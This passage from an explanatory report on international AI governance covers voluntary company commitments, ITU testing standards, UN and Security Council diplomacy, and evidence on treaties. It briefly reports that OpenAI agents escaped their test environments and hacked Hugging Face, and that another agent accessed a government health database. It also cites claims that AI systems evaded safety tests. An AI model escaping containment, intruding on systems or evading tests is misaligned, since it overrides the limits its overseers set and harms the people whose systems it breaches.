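Governments could address both problems, for example by cutting taxes on cheap phones or paying for training, but the Broadband Commission can only recommend such measures. ISPreview, a British website on internet services, called the commission's goals "soft political targets" because the commission has little ability to fund or deliver them. The criticism is fair, but legal authority would not have provided the funding.

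Better evidence would trace a national policy to one of the targets, for example by showing that a finance minister cut a tax on mobile data to reach the 2% threshold. ITU and UNESCO's report gives several examples of national strategies, including Uganda's 2024 digital agenda, but does not link them to the target on national plans. It describes Uganda's strategy as the result of research and collaboration since 2020, with support from the Islamic Development Bank and UNICEF. No independent evaluation that makes such a link has been found, though one may exist.

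The AI for Good Global Commission says on its website that the Broadband Commission has "tracked progress, shaped policy debates, and mobilized investments". The claim about tracking progress is well supported, because the Broadband Commission's yearly reports let anyone see which regions are behind. The claim about shaping policy debates is plausible. The claim about investments is hard to establish, since telephone companies have their own commercial reasons to build networks.

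### The White House commitments of 2023

The AI for Good Global Commission wants to secure "public-private commitments" on global problems. Unlike the broadband targets, these would be promises by particular companies and governments to act. AI companies have already made many promises of this kind, so the approach has a track record.

In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting publicly on what they can and cannot do. The White House did not set up a way to check whether the companies complied.

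In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed about three-quarters of the time. The whole team resolved the disagreements.

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. At least seven of the signatories have founding members on the AI for Good Global Commission: Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), Amazon (67%), Nvidia (50%), Salesforce (50%) and Cohere (43%). These seven averaged about 63%, somewhat better than the signatories as a whole.

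The scores varied a lot between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
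| Protecting models from theft | 23% |

The top score is inflated because half of the companies made no audio or image models and passed automatically. The other eight averaged 84%, still the best result. The score for protection from theft is 17% in the paper's abstract and 23% in its results, but it is the lowest either way.

The commitment on society's greatest challenges is closest to the AI for Good Global Commission's focus on impact. It covered supporting AI research on problems such as climate change and cancer, helping students and workers benefit from AI, and helping citizens understand the technology. Google, Microsoft and Salesforce scored 67% on it, while Anthropic and Cohere scored zero. None of the 16 companies met the part about helping citizens understand AI.

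These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company with excellent security could score zero for keeping the details private, perhaps for good reasons. The scores also don't show whether the promises changed anything. For example, all 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but a company that wants to sell a model would do that anyway.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

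At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each agreed to publish a safety framework, which is a plan for deciding when a model is too dangerous to build or release. Four more joined later. In their boldest promise, the companies said they would not develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits set in advance. The frameworks were due by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

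The deadline seems to have had some effect, since several companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, published their frameworks within days of it. But that month The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that monitors AI companies, found that most of the original 16 had fallen short on at least one part of the promise. In November 2025, eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, still had no published framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

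A company could also meet the deadline with a weak document. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic had the highest at 34%, and Cohere the lowest at 8%.

This is a demanding standard for a young industry, and the paper accepts that low scores may be natural. But by its calculation, a company that copied the best part of every competitor's framework would score 54%, so most companies could do much better without inventing anything. Many of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions like pausing development. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audits, in which staff outside the responsible team check whether a company follows its own rules.

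The promises have also changed over time. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared 12 pairs of successive framework versions from seven companies. Of the important changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. For example, one of Google DeepMind's danger thresholds was AI research progressing at about twice its 2020–2024 rate. The company later replaced this with "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which gives outsiders no number to check.

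The 75% figure makes the revisions look worse than they were overall, because it leaves out new commitments. Zhu also found 173 of these, and with them included, slightly under half of the important changes were for the worse.

The secrecy about these changes is harder to excuse. Where companies published an account of their changes, readers could not clearly identify 64% of the important ones from it. The figure falls to 30% if vague mentions count. Companies were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. The exact percentages are uncertain because Zhu was the only person to classify the changes and used AI models to check the results.

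Anthropic dropped the boldest promise, to pause on its own if necessary, in the third version of its framework. Stelling and colleagues credit the company with explaining the change publicly and at length. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that competition weakens such commitments, because a company that spends money on safety can lose ground to competitors that do not. A promise to pause alone is especially hard to keep, since a competitor can release a similar model in the meantime.

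The Seoul commitments had a lasting effect because they gave legislators voluntary safety frameworks to build on. California and the EU now both rely on such frameworks in their rules for AI developers. In California, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. However, some companies had begun publishing frameworks in 2023, before Seoul.

### Which promises did companies keep?

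Companies did best when a promise was precise. It is easy to check whether a company has published a safety framework, and 12 of 20 companies had. A promise to protect children has no obvious test, so a company can sincerely believe it has kept the promise while its critics disagree. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for working with child protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms makes child abuse harder to detect.

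The effort and risk involved in a commitment seem to matter at least as much. All 16 companies that signed the White House commitments joined a forum for sharing information, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. Joining a forum takes little effort, while giving officials access to an unreleased model takes staff time and may reveal a weakness. Precise wording alone would probably not have closed that gap.

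A deadline helps outsiders point out when a company is late. The Midas Project could do so in February 2025 because the Seoul commitments set a date for publishing frameworks. Most of the White House commitments had no deadline, so a company with nothing to show after 18 months could say it was still working on them.

Companies scored fairly well on the White House commitment to report on their models. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers used only public documents, which made this the easiest commitment for a company to prove it had kept. Public reporting does make checking possible, and Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report about six months after making a promise, explaining what they did to keep it.

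Neither set of commitments came with an official outside checker. Universities and non-profits checked compliance afterwards, often with incomplete information. Their scores may encourage companies to improve, because companies care about their reputation with regulators and potential employees. But no one has tested this well, and the two sets of commitments differ in too many ways to show which feature mattered most.

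### How does the AI for Good Global Commission compare?

| Feature | Broadband Commission | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | AI for Good Global Commission, so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise wording | Yes, for most targets | Rarely | For publishing a framework, but companies chose their own limits on risk | No commitments published |
| Deadline | 2025 | Mostly none | February 2025 for frameworks | None |
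| Public reporting | A yearly report | Required by one of the eight commitments | Companies had to publish their frameworks | No stated requirement |
| Outside checking | ITU and World Bank data, though the ITU also helps to run the commission | None built in | None built in | No stated plan |

The column is empty partly because the commission is new and has met only once. But the commission's description of its methods does not include a way to measure its initiatives or commitments. The Broadband Commission had its first targets within about a year of starting, so it is reasonable to expect targets from the AI commission by the 2027 summit.

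Companies and governments could make much more useful promises than most of those on the White House list. For example, if Google and Microsoft agreed to the tests in Hausa and Kinyarwanda suggested earlier, they could name the models they would test, set a date, publish the results and let universities in Nigeria and Rwanda repeat the tests. People outside the commission could then tell if a company missed the date or hid a bad result.

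Companies are free to refuse stricter terms, and some might. The commission would then have to choose between a vague pledge from all 27 of its business members and a precise one from a few. The White House experience suggests the precise pledge would be better, because the vague commitments attracted most of the leading American developers but left researchers arguing about what counted as keeping them. The yearly summit would be a natural deadline, since the commissioners already meet there and could ask each company for its results.

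## Can technical standards do what the commission cannot?

Technical standards can make a company's promise to test its AI easier to check by establishing an agreed way to run the test. Governments can also make a standard compulsory by law, and customers can do so by contract. The ITU has adopted standards for testing AI models, but no known law or contract requires anyone to use them. The AI for Good Global Commission has no formal say over the ITU's standards work.

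### How the ITU makes a standard

ITU members write Recommendations in study groups, each covering a technical field such as security or multimedia. A government or company proposes a subject, and once the group accepts it, volunteer editors draft a text. Other members propose changes and negotiate them at meetings. In an ITU (2025) report, Seizo Onoe, the director of the agency's standards bureau, wrote that "every step forward is determined by consensus decision".

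Most drafts then follow a fast approval procedure. After the study group consents to a draft, ITU member governments and companies have four weeks to comment. If no one raises a substantive problem, the draft becomes a Recommendation. Otherwise the editors revise it, and members either review it again or settle the matter at the study group's next meeting.

Drafts with implications for policy or regulation take longer. The ITU consults governments for at least three months, and 70% of those that reply must agree to let the study group consider the draft for approval. At the study group's meeting, a single government can block it.

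By November 2025, the ITU had published or was developing more than 470 AI standards. Many deal with subjects such as smart cities or the management of telephone networks, and have little to do with whether AI is safe.

### How a voluntary standard becomes compulsory

A legislature can turn a standard into law by citing it, as the EU did with phone chargers. In 2009, Apple, Samsung, Nokia and other phone makers promised the European Commission that they would adopt a common micro-USB charger. The number of charger types fell from about 30 to three, but the promise allowed adaptors, so Apple kept its own socket. In 2011, the ITU approved a Recommendation for a universal charger, but companies were also free to ignore it.

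An industry group published the design of a newer plug, USB-C, in 2014. Two years later, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment, adopted it as an international standard. In 2022, the EU passed a law that requires phones, tablets and many other portable devices to have the socket described in EN IEC 62680-1-3, the European version of the IEC standard. The law has applied to phones since December 2024 and to laptops since April 2026, and national authorities can remove noncompliant products from the market. Apple switched new iPhones to USB-C worldwide in 2023, before the deadline.

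The legislators made the engineers' design mandatory. But it is easy to check whether a plug fits a socket, while experts can disagree for years about whether a test shows that an AI model is safe. A law that cites a standard also needs updating when the technology changes, and AI changes much faster than chargers.

Buyers can make a standard binding without a new law by writing it into a contract. If Rwanda's health ministry wanted a chatbot for its clinics, it could require bidders to test their models by an ITU method and reach a certain score. The winner would then have to meet that score under its contract. Private companies do this too. Telephone operators often specify ITU standards when they order fibre-optic equipment, so that products from different manufacturers work together. Such a contract binds only the supplier that signs it.

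The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade puts pressure on governments instead. A country that chooses to regulate a product must generally use the relevant international standard as a basis, unless that standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the regulation's purpose. Peru won a case against the EU on this point in 2002. The EU had reserved the name "sardines" for one species common in European waters, while an international food standard let sellers use the name for other species with a qualifier such as "Pacific". The EU changed its rule the following year.

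This agreement covers goods but not services, which limits its relevance to AI. A robot is a good, so an ITU standard for robots could affect the rules a country sets for imports. A chatbot that runs on a server abroad is probably a service, so the agreement probably wouldn't cover it.

### What F.748.44 tests

ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025), better known as F.748.44, is a Recommendation on how to benchmark foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and many other AI products. It covers understanding, content generation, reasoning, knowledge, reliability and robustness. Robustness usually means how well a model handles unusual or faulty input.

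The standard also covers test questions, methods and tools, and grading by software and by people. According to ITU's *Foundation Models Evaluation & Assessment*, the test sets include multiple-choice and subjective questions of varying difficulty.

None of the standard's headings concerns safety, so a model could score well on all six qualities and still give a user detailed help with a cyberattack. A follow-up standard from December 2025, F.748.77, partly fills this gap by adding security to the criteria. CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models* describes its workflow, which runs from planning a test to the "potential publication" of the results. A developer could therefore presumably follow the standard without publishing a bad result.

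The ITU names four editors for F.748.44 but not their employers. Two of the names, Yuntao Wang and Qing Liu, also appear in a Chinese report on AI standards (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025). That report lists one at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-backed research institute, and the other at China Telecom. They are probably the same people, although both names are common.

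ITU members registered the F.748.44 project in June 2024. The study group consented to the draft on 24 January 2025, and the ITU approved it seven weeks later, on 16 March, through the fast procedure for texts without implications for policy or regulation. If governments used F.748.44 to decide which models are fit for sale, they would give a regulatory role to a text they had approved as purely technical.

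The ITU suggests that developers could use the standard to improve their models and customers could use it to choose between them. No developer, customer or government is publicly known to have done either. The main sign of interest is a testing system based on the standard, which CAICT and others are building.

### The initiatives at the July summit

Stokel-Walker reports that backers of that testing system describe it as global public infrastructure for evaluating AI, and that the AI for Good summit hosted the launch of an international initiative to develop it. The launch was probably at a workshop on 8 July, because the agenda in Future Ethics' *UN AI for Good 2026* (2026) includes developing evaluation systems together. The organisers described the workshop as an "open, exploratory discussion". No results had come to light by early December.

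The summit also featured two ITU focus groups, temporary groups that do early work on possible standards and admit people from outside the ITU. One covers embodied AI, which controls robots or other physical machines. Stokel-Walker included it among the week's launches, but the ITU had set it up on 19 February. The confusion probably comes from a summit session that aimed to "formally introduce" the group, according to AI for Good's *Embodied AI for multimedia technologies from perception to human collaboration*.

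The embodied AI group has made the most visible progress. It held its third full meeting in Hangzhou from 13 to 16 October, with nearly 400 experts from 43 countries, as Zhang and Cui (2026), in *43国专家齐聚杭州 合力推进具身智能国际标准建设*, reported for Xinhua. An expert from CAICT chairs the group, according to a local news report, Xie, Tu and Li's *43国专家本周聚首杭州滨江，具身智能标准焦点组首次走出日内瓦* (2026). Two drafts were due for approval in Hangzhou:

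- CAICT and a research institute of the oil company PetroChina led a specification for collecting the many kinds of data that robots learn from.
- China's State Grid and a Chilean power company wrote one for robots that find and remove foreign objects inside sealed, gas-filled equipment at electrical substations.

A power company could put the second of these directly into a contract. It is unclear whether the meeting approved either draft. The group's terms of reference, ITU's *Focus Group on Embodied Artificial Intelligence for Multimedia Technologies (FG-EAI)*, set its lifetime at one year from its first meeting, which the ITU scheduled for May 2026. The group already plans to meet in June 2027, so it seems to expect an extension.

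The other focus group, on trust and identity for humans and AI agents, did begin in July. If an AI agent asks a bank to transfer money, the bank needs to know whose agent it is and whether the owner authorised the payment. The group plans to develop ways to check this, common definitions and, according to the ITU, benchmarks for continuously testing agents' security. Its supporters include Huawei, China Mobile, the French technology company Thales, and the French and South Korean governments.

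The ITU scheduled the agent group's first meeting for 30 November and 1 December in Paris, and the second for January 2027 in Geneva. No account of the Paris meeting had appeared by early December.

Neither group can adopt an ITU Recommendation. Each passes its work to a study group, which must take it through the normal approval process. Companies don't always make this clear. *中国移动牵头服务于具身智能的云边端协同ITU-T国际标准立项* (Zhao, Su and Tang, 2026), an article supplied by China Mobile, describes the company's project in the embodied AI group as a new international standard due in December 2026. Whatever the group publishes that month will only be a possible basis for a standard.

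### Why supporters see standards as the practical route

Bilel Jamoussi, deputy director of the ITU's standards bureau, told the summit that international standards were the most practical starting point for cooperation on AI governance, where consensus "has proven elusive". Engineers from rival countries can agree on how to measure a model's reasoning without agreeing on free speech or surveillance.

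Standards can also be much quicker than treaties. F.748.44 took nine months from registration to approval, while the Council of Europe's AI convention had only one ratification two years after it opened for signature. But the difference is not surprising, since a government accepts legal duties by ratifying the convention but not by allowing a voluntary standard to be approved.

Philippe Metzger, the IEC's secretary-general, told Stokel-Walker that standards give a company credibility, adding, "It gives you access to markets. It also makes you more bankable." A small developer in Nairobi could find it easier to persuade a foreign hospital or lender with results from a test they recognise. Metzger and Jamoussi both work for standards bodies, so they have an interest in this view, but the phone system and the electrical industry offer plenty of evidence for it.

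Companies have stronger commercial reasons to adopt some AI standards than others. A company whose agents can't prove their identity to banks will lose business, so it has a good reason to adopt a common method. But a safety test may reveal a problem that delays a product, so a company may prefer not to run one unless customers or regulators ask for the result.

### Who decides what to measure?

Stokel-Walker warned that the people who write benchmarks decide what counts as safe, capable and trustworthy. One of their choices is which languages to test. According to Future Ethics, the UN's Scientific Panel reported that AI working in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, translated smallpox as syphilis and confused antibiotics with insecticide. A benchmark in English and Chinese would miss these mistakes, and a hospital could buy the model because of its excellent score.

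Chinese institutions play a large part in these decisions at the ITU. Arnaud Taddei, who works for the American chipmaker Broadcom and chairs the ITU study group on security, complained at the summit that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is. He said his friends in China had "planned it" and "organized themselves". China Mobile openly says in its article that the robot project will strengthen the company's influence over international standards. The project's design relies on types of fibre network that are already in use.

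CAICT also has an interest in how buyers compare models, because it promotes China's open models while helping to write the tests that customers might use to choose between them and American ones. Its president, Yu Xiaohui, told Semafor (*China pitches the world on open-source AI*, 2026) that open source was good for all countries, and Chinese officials at the summit promoted their country's open models to poorer countries.

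None of this makes the standards bad, and American officials pursue national interests too. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, says its AI centre will "advocate for U.S. interests" in international discussions on evaluation. Western companies also help lead the ITU's agent group. Its co-chairs come from Thales and the American company Cognizant, and its two vice-chairs come from Huawei and Knostic, an American security company. The embodied AI group looks more one-sided. Experts from the United States, Britain and Canada were expected at the Hangzhou meeting, but attending gives them less influence than writing the draft.

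Many Western governments do this work elsewhere. Britain, Japan and Singapore led the joint exercise on AI safety in different languages, and the other participants included Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Singapore has also proposed a standard for testing generative AI through the IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It covers red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), which does not appear in the headings of F.748.44. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) reports that more than 35 national bodies, including those of the United States and China, attended the April meeting that considered the proposal.

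A government that wants to write an AI test into law may have several to choose from, and it may not pick the ITU's. The EU, for example, asked European standards bodies to write the standards that support its AI Act.

A government still has to decide what should happen after a bad result, whichever test it picks. A testing standard can help an inspector measure how readily a model assists with a cyberattack, but it doesn't oblige the developer to withdraw the model. Someone with legal authority has to set the limit and enforce it, as the EU did for chargers.

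### Does the commission have any say over standards?

The AI for Good Global Commission has no formal role in the ITU's standards work. The agent group reports to Study Group 17 and the embodied AI group to Study Group 21. The members of those study groups decide what becomes a Recommendation.

The commission's clearest link to standards work is Bogdan-Martin, who leads the ITU and is the commission's permanent vice-chair. She can draw the commissioners' attention to a standard, but she cannot approve one on their behalf. Some commissioners have more direct influence through their own organisations. ZTE and Orange take part in ITU standards work as members, and the ministry led by Singapore's commissioner, Josephine Teo, oversees the agency that helped host the ISO and IEC meeting.

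The commission could still make the ITU's standards more useful. It could ask Google, Microsoft and Anthropic to send safety researchers to the study group that wrote F.748.44, where they could propose the missing tests. Its eight national governments could then require the test results when they buy AI, which would make the tests compulsory for any company that wanted those contracts.

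## Is a binding global agreement on AI within reach, and would it work?

A treaty that binds all the leading AI powers looks unlikely in the next two years, mainly because the United States opposes global governance of AI. But support for international rules grew quickly in the second half of 2026, and the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents. Research on past treaties suggests that binding rules often fail too, especially when no one enforces them.

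### The difficulty of getting 193 states to agree

At the AI for Good summit in July 2026, someone asked Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, how the UN could give poorer countries real power over the rules for AI. She replied that agreement among 193 member states was "almost impossible", Stokel-Walker reports. She added that "we would never be able to build this again", apparently meaning the UN itself.

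Anja Kaspersen of the IEEE called a treaty before the 2027 Global Dialogue "difficult", which is an understatement, since the Dialogue is in May and no draft treaty is publicly known. She also doubted that the most important decisions are made through treaties. In her view, engineers and companies make many of them when they design systems and write standards. Lamanauskas of the ITU was even more pessimistic about binding rules.

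A treaty can take effect without all 193 states, so a treaty doesn't have to be as hard to achieve as Baerbock's remark suggests. Governments still agree on some treaties, though it can take years. The General Assembly decided to negotiate its cybercrime convention in December 2019 and adopted the text five years later. Members of the World Health Organization took almost three and a half years to agree on a pandemic treaty, even though COVID-19 had just killed millions of people.

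That pace is a serious problem for AI. If the software tasks that AI agents can handle keep doubling every seven months or faster, as the Scientific Panel's figures suggest, they will double more than eight times in five years. A treaty negotiated over that period could easily cover systems that are no longer in use.

### What the United States has said

The US government's opposition is a bigger obstacle to a binding agreement than the number of countries involved. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

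The US position did not soften in 2026. On 25 June, Jacob Helberg of the State Department rejected a global framework and proposed "innovation sovereignty" instead, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Under this approach, countries should help their entrepreneurs and researchers contribute to new technology, in partnership with other free-market economies. On 22 September, President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

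Kratsios returned to the Security Council the next day. He saw no reason to pause AI development or create new global structures to constrain it, and thought countries should make their own rules, according to Anadolu's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*.

These statements reject global control but not all cooperation. In his 2025 speech to the General Assembly, Trump proposed an AI system to help check compliance with the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. But his term runs until January 2029, and the United States would join a broad AI treaty before then only if he changed his mind.

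### How support for international rules grew

Supporters of an agreement could cite more in their favor by late November than in July. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that Guterres said at the Global Dialogue that any future agreement must be "worthy of global trust" and put safety first, especially children's. He also announced four initiatives, which *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists as a child safety pledge, a network for building AI skills, a global fund for AI and a project on environmental transparency. None of these needs a treaty, which may be why he could announce them so early.

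Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, went further on 21 September. Their joint statement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), warns that AI systems have recently evaded safety tests and broken into real-world systems. It makes three requests:

- Companies should develop open safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and enough access for independent evaluators.
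- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise.
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, help to verify compliance and convene states when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

The proposed institution would be more powerful than any existing UN body on AI, but governments have promised only to "explore" the idea and could drop it later. The statement does not mention a treaty or specify who would make the testing mandatory. If a model became able to break into banks without human help, the institution could call governments to a meeting, but nothing in the statement would let it stop the developer.

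The 22 signatories of the Call for Control at its launch were leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, put the number of countries at 21 a day later. The list includes Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The United States and China did not sign, and Britain, France, India and Japan were not on the launch list.

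Four of the eight governments with members on the AI for Good Global Commission signed: Estonia, Iceland, Kazakhstan and Singapore. They evidently don't regard the commission as a substitute for stronger oversight. Rwanda, whose president co-chairs the commission, was not among the first signatories. Kazakhstan and South Africa had also signed the agreement to create China's WAICO, which did not stop them from asking for international checks on AI.

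### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

France, which held the Security Council's presidency that month, convened a meeting on the risks of the most advanced AI. It was the Council's first on the safety of increasingly capable systems, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The subject had become less hypothetical since July, when a group of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

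The speakers included Scientific Panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI head Sam Altman, and Anthropic head Dario Amodei. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports these proposals.

| Subject | Bengio | Altman | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI incidents | A common definition and a shared way to report them | Fast, accurate reporting and secure channels for warnings | A notification system for incidents that affect global security |
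| Testing | Not reported | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks | Common tests for misuse and loss of control |
| Agreements between states | Agreements to promote AI that is safe by design | Not reported | Narrow agreements first, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, with systems to verify commitments |

All three wanted governments to hear about serious incidents, which makes incident reporting the most promising subject for an early agreement. Reporting is also a fairly light burden on developers, since a company can report an accident and keep selling the model that caused it.

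Altman and Amodei have commercial interests in international oversight. Large companies can usually afford testing and reporting more easily than small competitors can, and common standards would spare them from meeting different ones in every country. But both asked for this oversight one day after their own president had rejected it, so publicity seems unlikely to be their only motive.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, thought the biggest risk was instead an imbalance of AI power between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He wanted developers to share full records of what their agents had done, and he opposed keeping the most capable systems entirely closed. A treaty that let only a few licensed companies build advanced AI could make the imbalance worse.

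The permanent members of the Council also disagreed. France wanted governments to write rules together at the UN. According to Xinhua, Russia's representative said each country should decide how to keep AI under human control, and that any dialogue should be between governments and based on consensus. Requiring consensus would let Russia block rules it disliked, and limiting the dialogue to governments would leave companies and civil society with less influence than they have in the Global Dialogue.

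### From Paris to Bridgetown

France tried again on 10 November, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised to have ways to shut their systems down. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the call was too weak (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). In a separate declaration on AI safety and security the same day, governments accepted that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

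Barbados and the UN then held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. More than 250 people from governments, companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society attended, according to Xinhua. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Guterres asked UN members to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with credible, independent oversight.

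A framework could be a treaty or a voluntary agreement. Guterres wanted countries to use comparable tests and common terms and to learn from serious incidents, while leaving room for different national approaches, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). Such a framework is much more achievable than a single global rulebook. But Guterres leaves office at the end of December, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline.

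The summit's Bridgetown Call to Action urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries. That investment would help with safety too, because a country can't check a model for itself without trained people and computers. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne thought the summit had heeded the Call for Control, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

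Two days later, a vote in New York showed how easily governments can still disagree about AI. A General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on the UN's role in discussing non-military AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the EU accused the draft of trying to influence a separate UN process before talks on it had properly begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural.

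The vote is weaker evidence against a treaty than it appears. Norway voted against the draft two months after helping to write the Call for Control, so opposing this text did not necessarily mean opposing international rules. But the resolution would not have been binding, and governments will presumably argue harder over a binding text.

### What the United States and China have agreed

In late September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls AI "Super Intelligence". *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that some experts still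 considered the steps important.

The channel could be very useful in an emergency. If an AI agent running in China shut down an American hospital's computers, officials could ask whether it was an accident before anyone retaliated. But the channel does not restrict what a company in either country may build.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November and agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this will work. Xi and Joe Biden had made a narrower statement in 2024 about human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. By early December, neither country was known to have taken any further step towards a treaty.

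China sounds more willing than the United States to accept global rules. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. China risks little by taking this position while the United States refuses, because no one is yet asking to send inspectors into Chinese data centres. Its willingness would be easier to judge if the United States agreed to such oversight.

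### Do treaties achieve their aims?

Many treaties do not work as intended, according to *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman, Prativa Baral and colleagues in the journal PNAS. The team found 224 studies that quantified the effects of treaties and combined the results of the 82 stronger ones in a meta-analysis, a statistical method for estimating an overall effect.

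Only treaties on trade and finance consistently did what governments intended. Treaties on human rights, the environment, security, humanitarian matters and the sea mostly did not. Enforcement was the only feature of treaty design that showed potential to improve results in these other fields. The treaties that worked seemed to do so by changing what governments expected of one another, rather than through slower legal processes.

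Trade treaties are easier to enforce than human rights treaties because a country harmed by a violation has both a reason and a means to respond. Under World Trade Organization rules, a government that wins a case can eventually raise tariffs on a country that refuses to comply. A government that tortures prisoners mostly harms its own people, so other governments have less reason to accept the burden of punishing it.

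Other research is more favourable to treaties. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), the political scientist Beth Simmons found that human rights treaties made the most difference in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable dictatorships, where people could use them in court and in campaigns. Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that human rights monitors had become stricter over time, which hid real improvements. After correcting for this, he found that countries that had joined the UN's convention against torture tended to treat people better than those that had not.

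A review of this kind can also miss the largest treaty successes. Every UN member has joined the Montreal Protocol, which has helped the ozone layer recover, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with. But the protocol also supports Hoffman's point about enforcement, because it restricts trade in the banned chemicals with non-members.

The review compares treaties with the absence of a treaty, so it does not show that voluntary commitments work better, and AI companies' mixed record on those gives little reason to think they do. For AI, the review suggests that governments should worry less about whether an agreement is binding and more about what happens to a country that breaks it. One obvious penalty would be to stop selling that country advanced chips. The United States, home of Nvidia, could do the most to impose this penalty, but it is also the country most opposed to the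 rules.

### How could anyone check compliance?

Enforcement depends on detecting violations. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union, which helped create the treaty, secretly ran a huge germ weapons programme for years after joining. The convention already forbids states to develop such weapons by any method, including AI, so Amodei's proposed ban would add little unless it came with checks or required governments to make developers test and block their models.

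A limit on training very large models would be easier to check, because training them takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes a system modelled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Developers would report any training run that used more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and government safety institutes would test the resulting model. No training run had been that large when Belfield proposed the threshold.

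The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit had worked out in 2023 how inspectors could catch a developer that didn't report, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* His scheme has three parts:

1. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training.
2. The developer would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would check that the snapshots from a sample of chips matched them.
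3. Governments would track sales of advanced chips so that no one could build up a secret stock.

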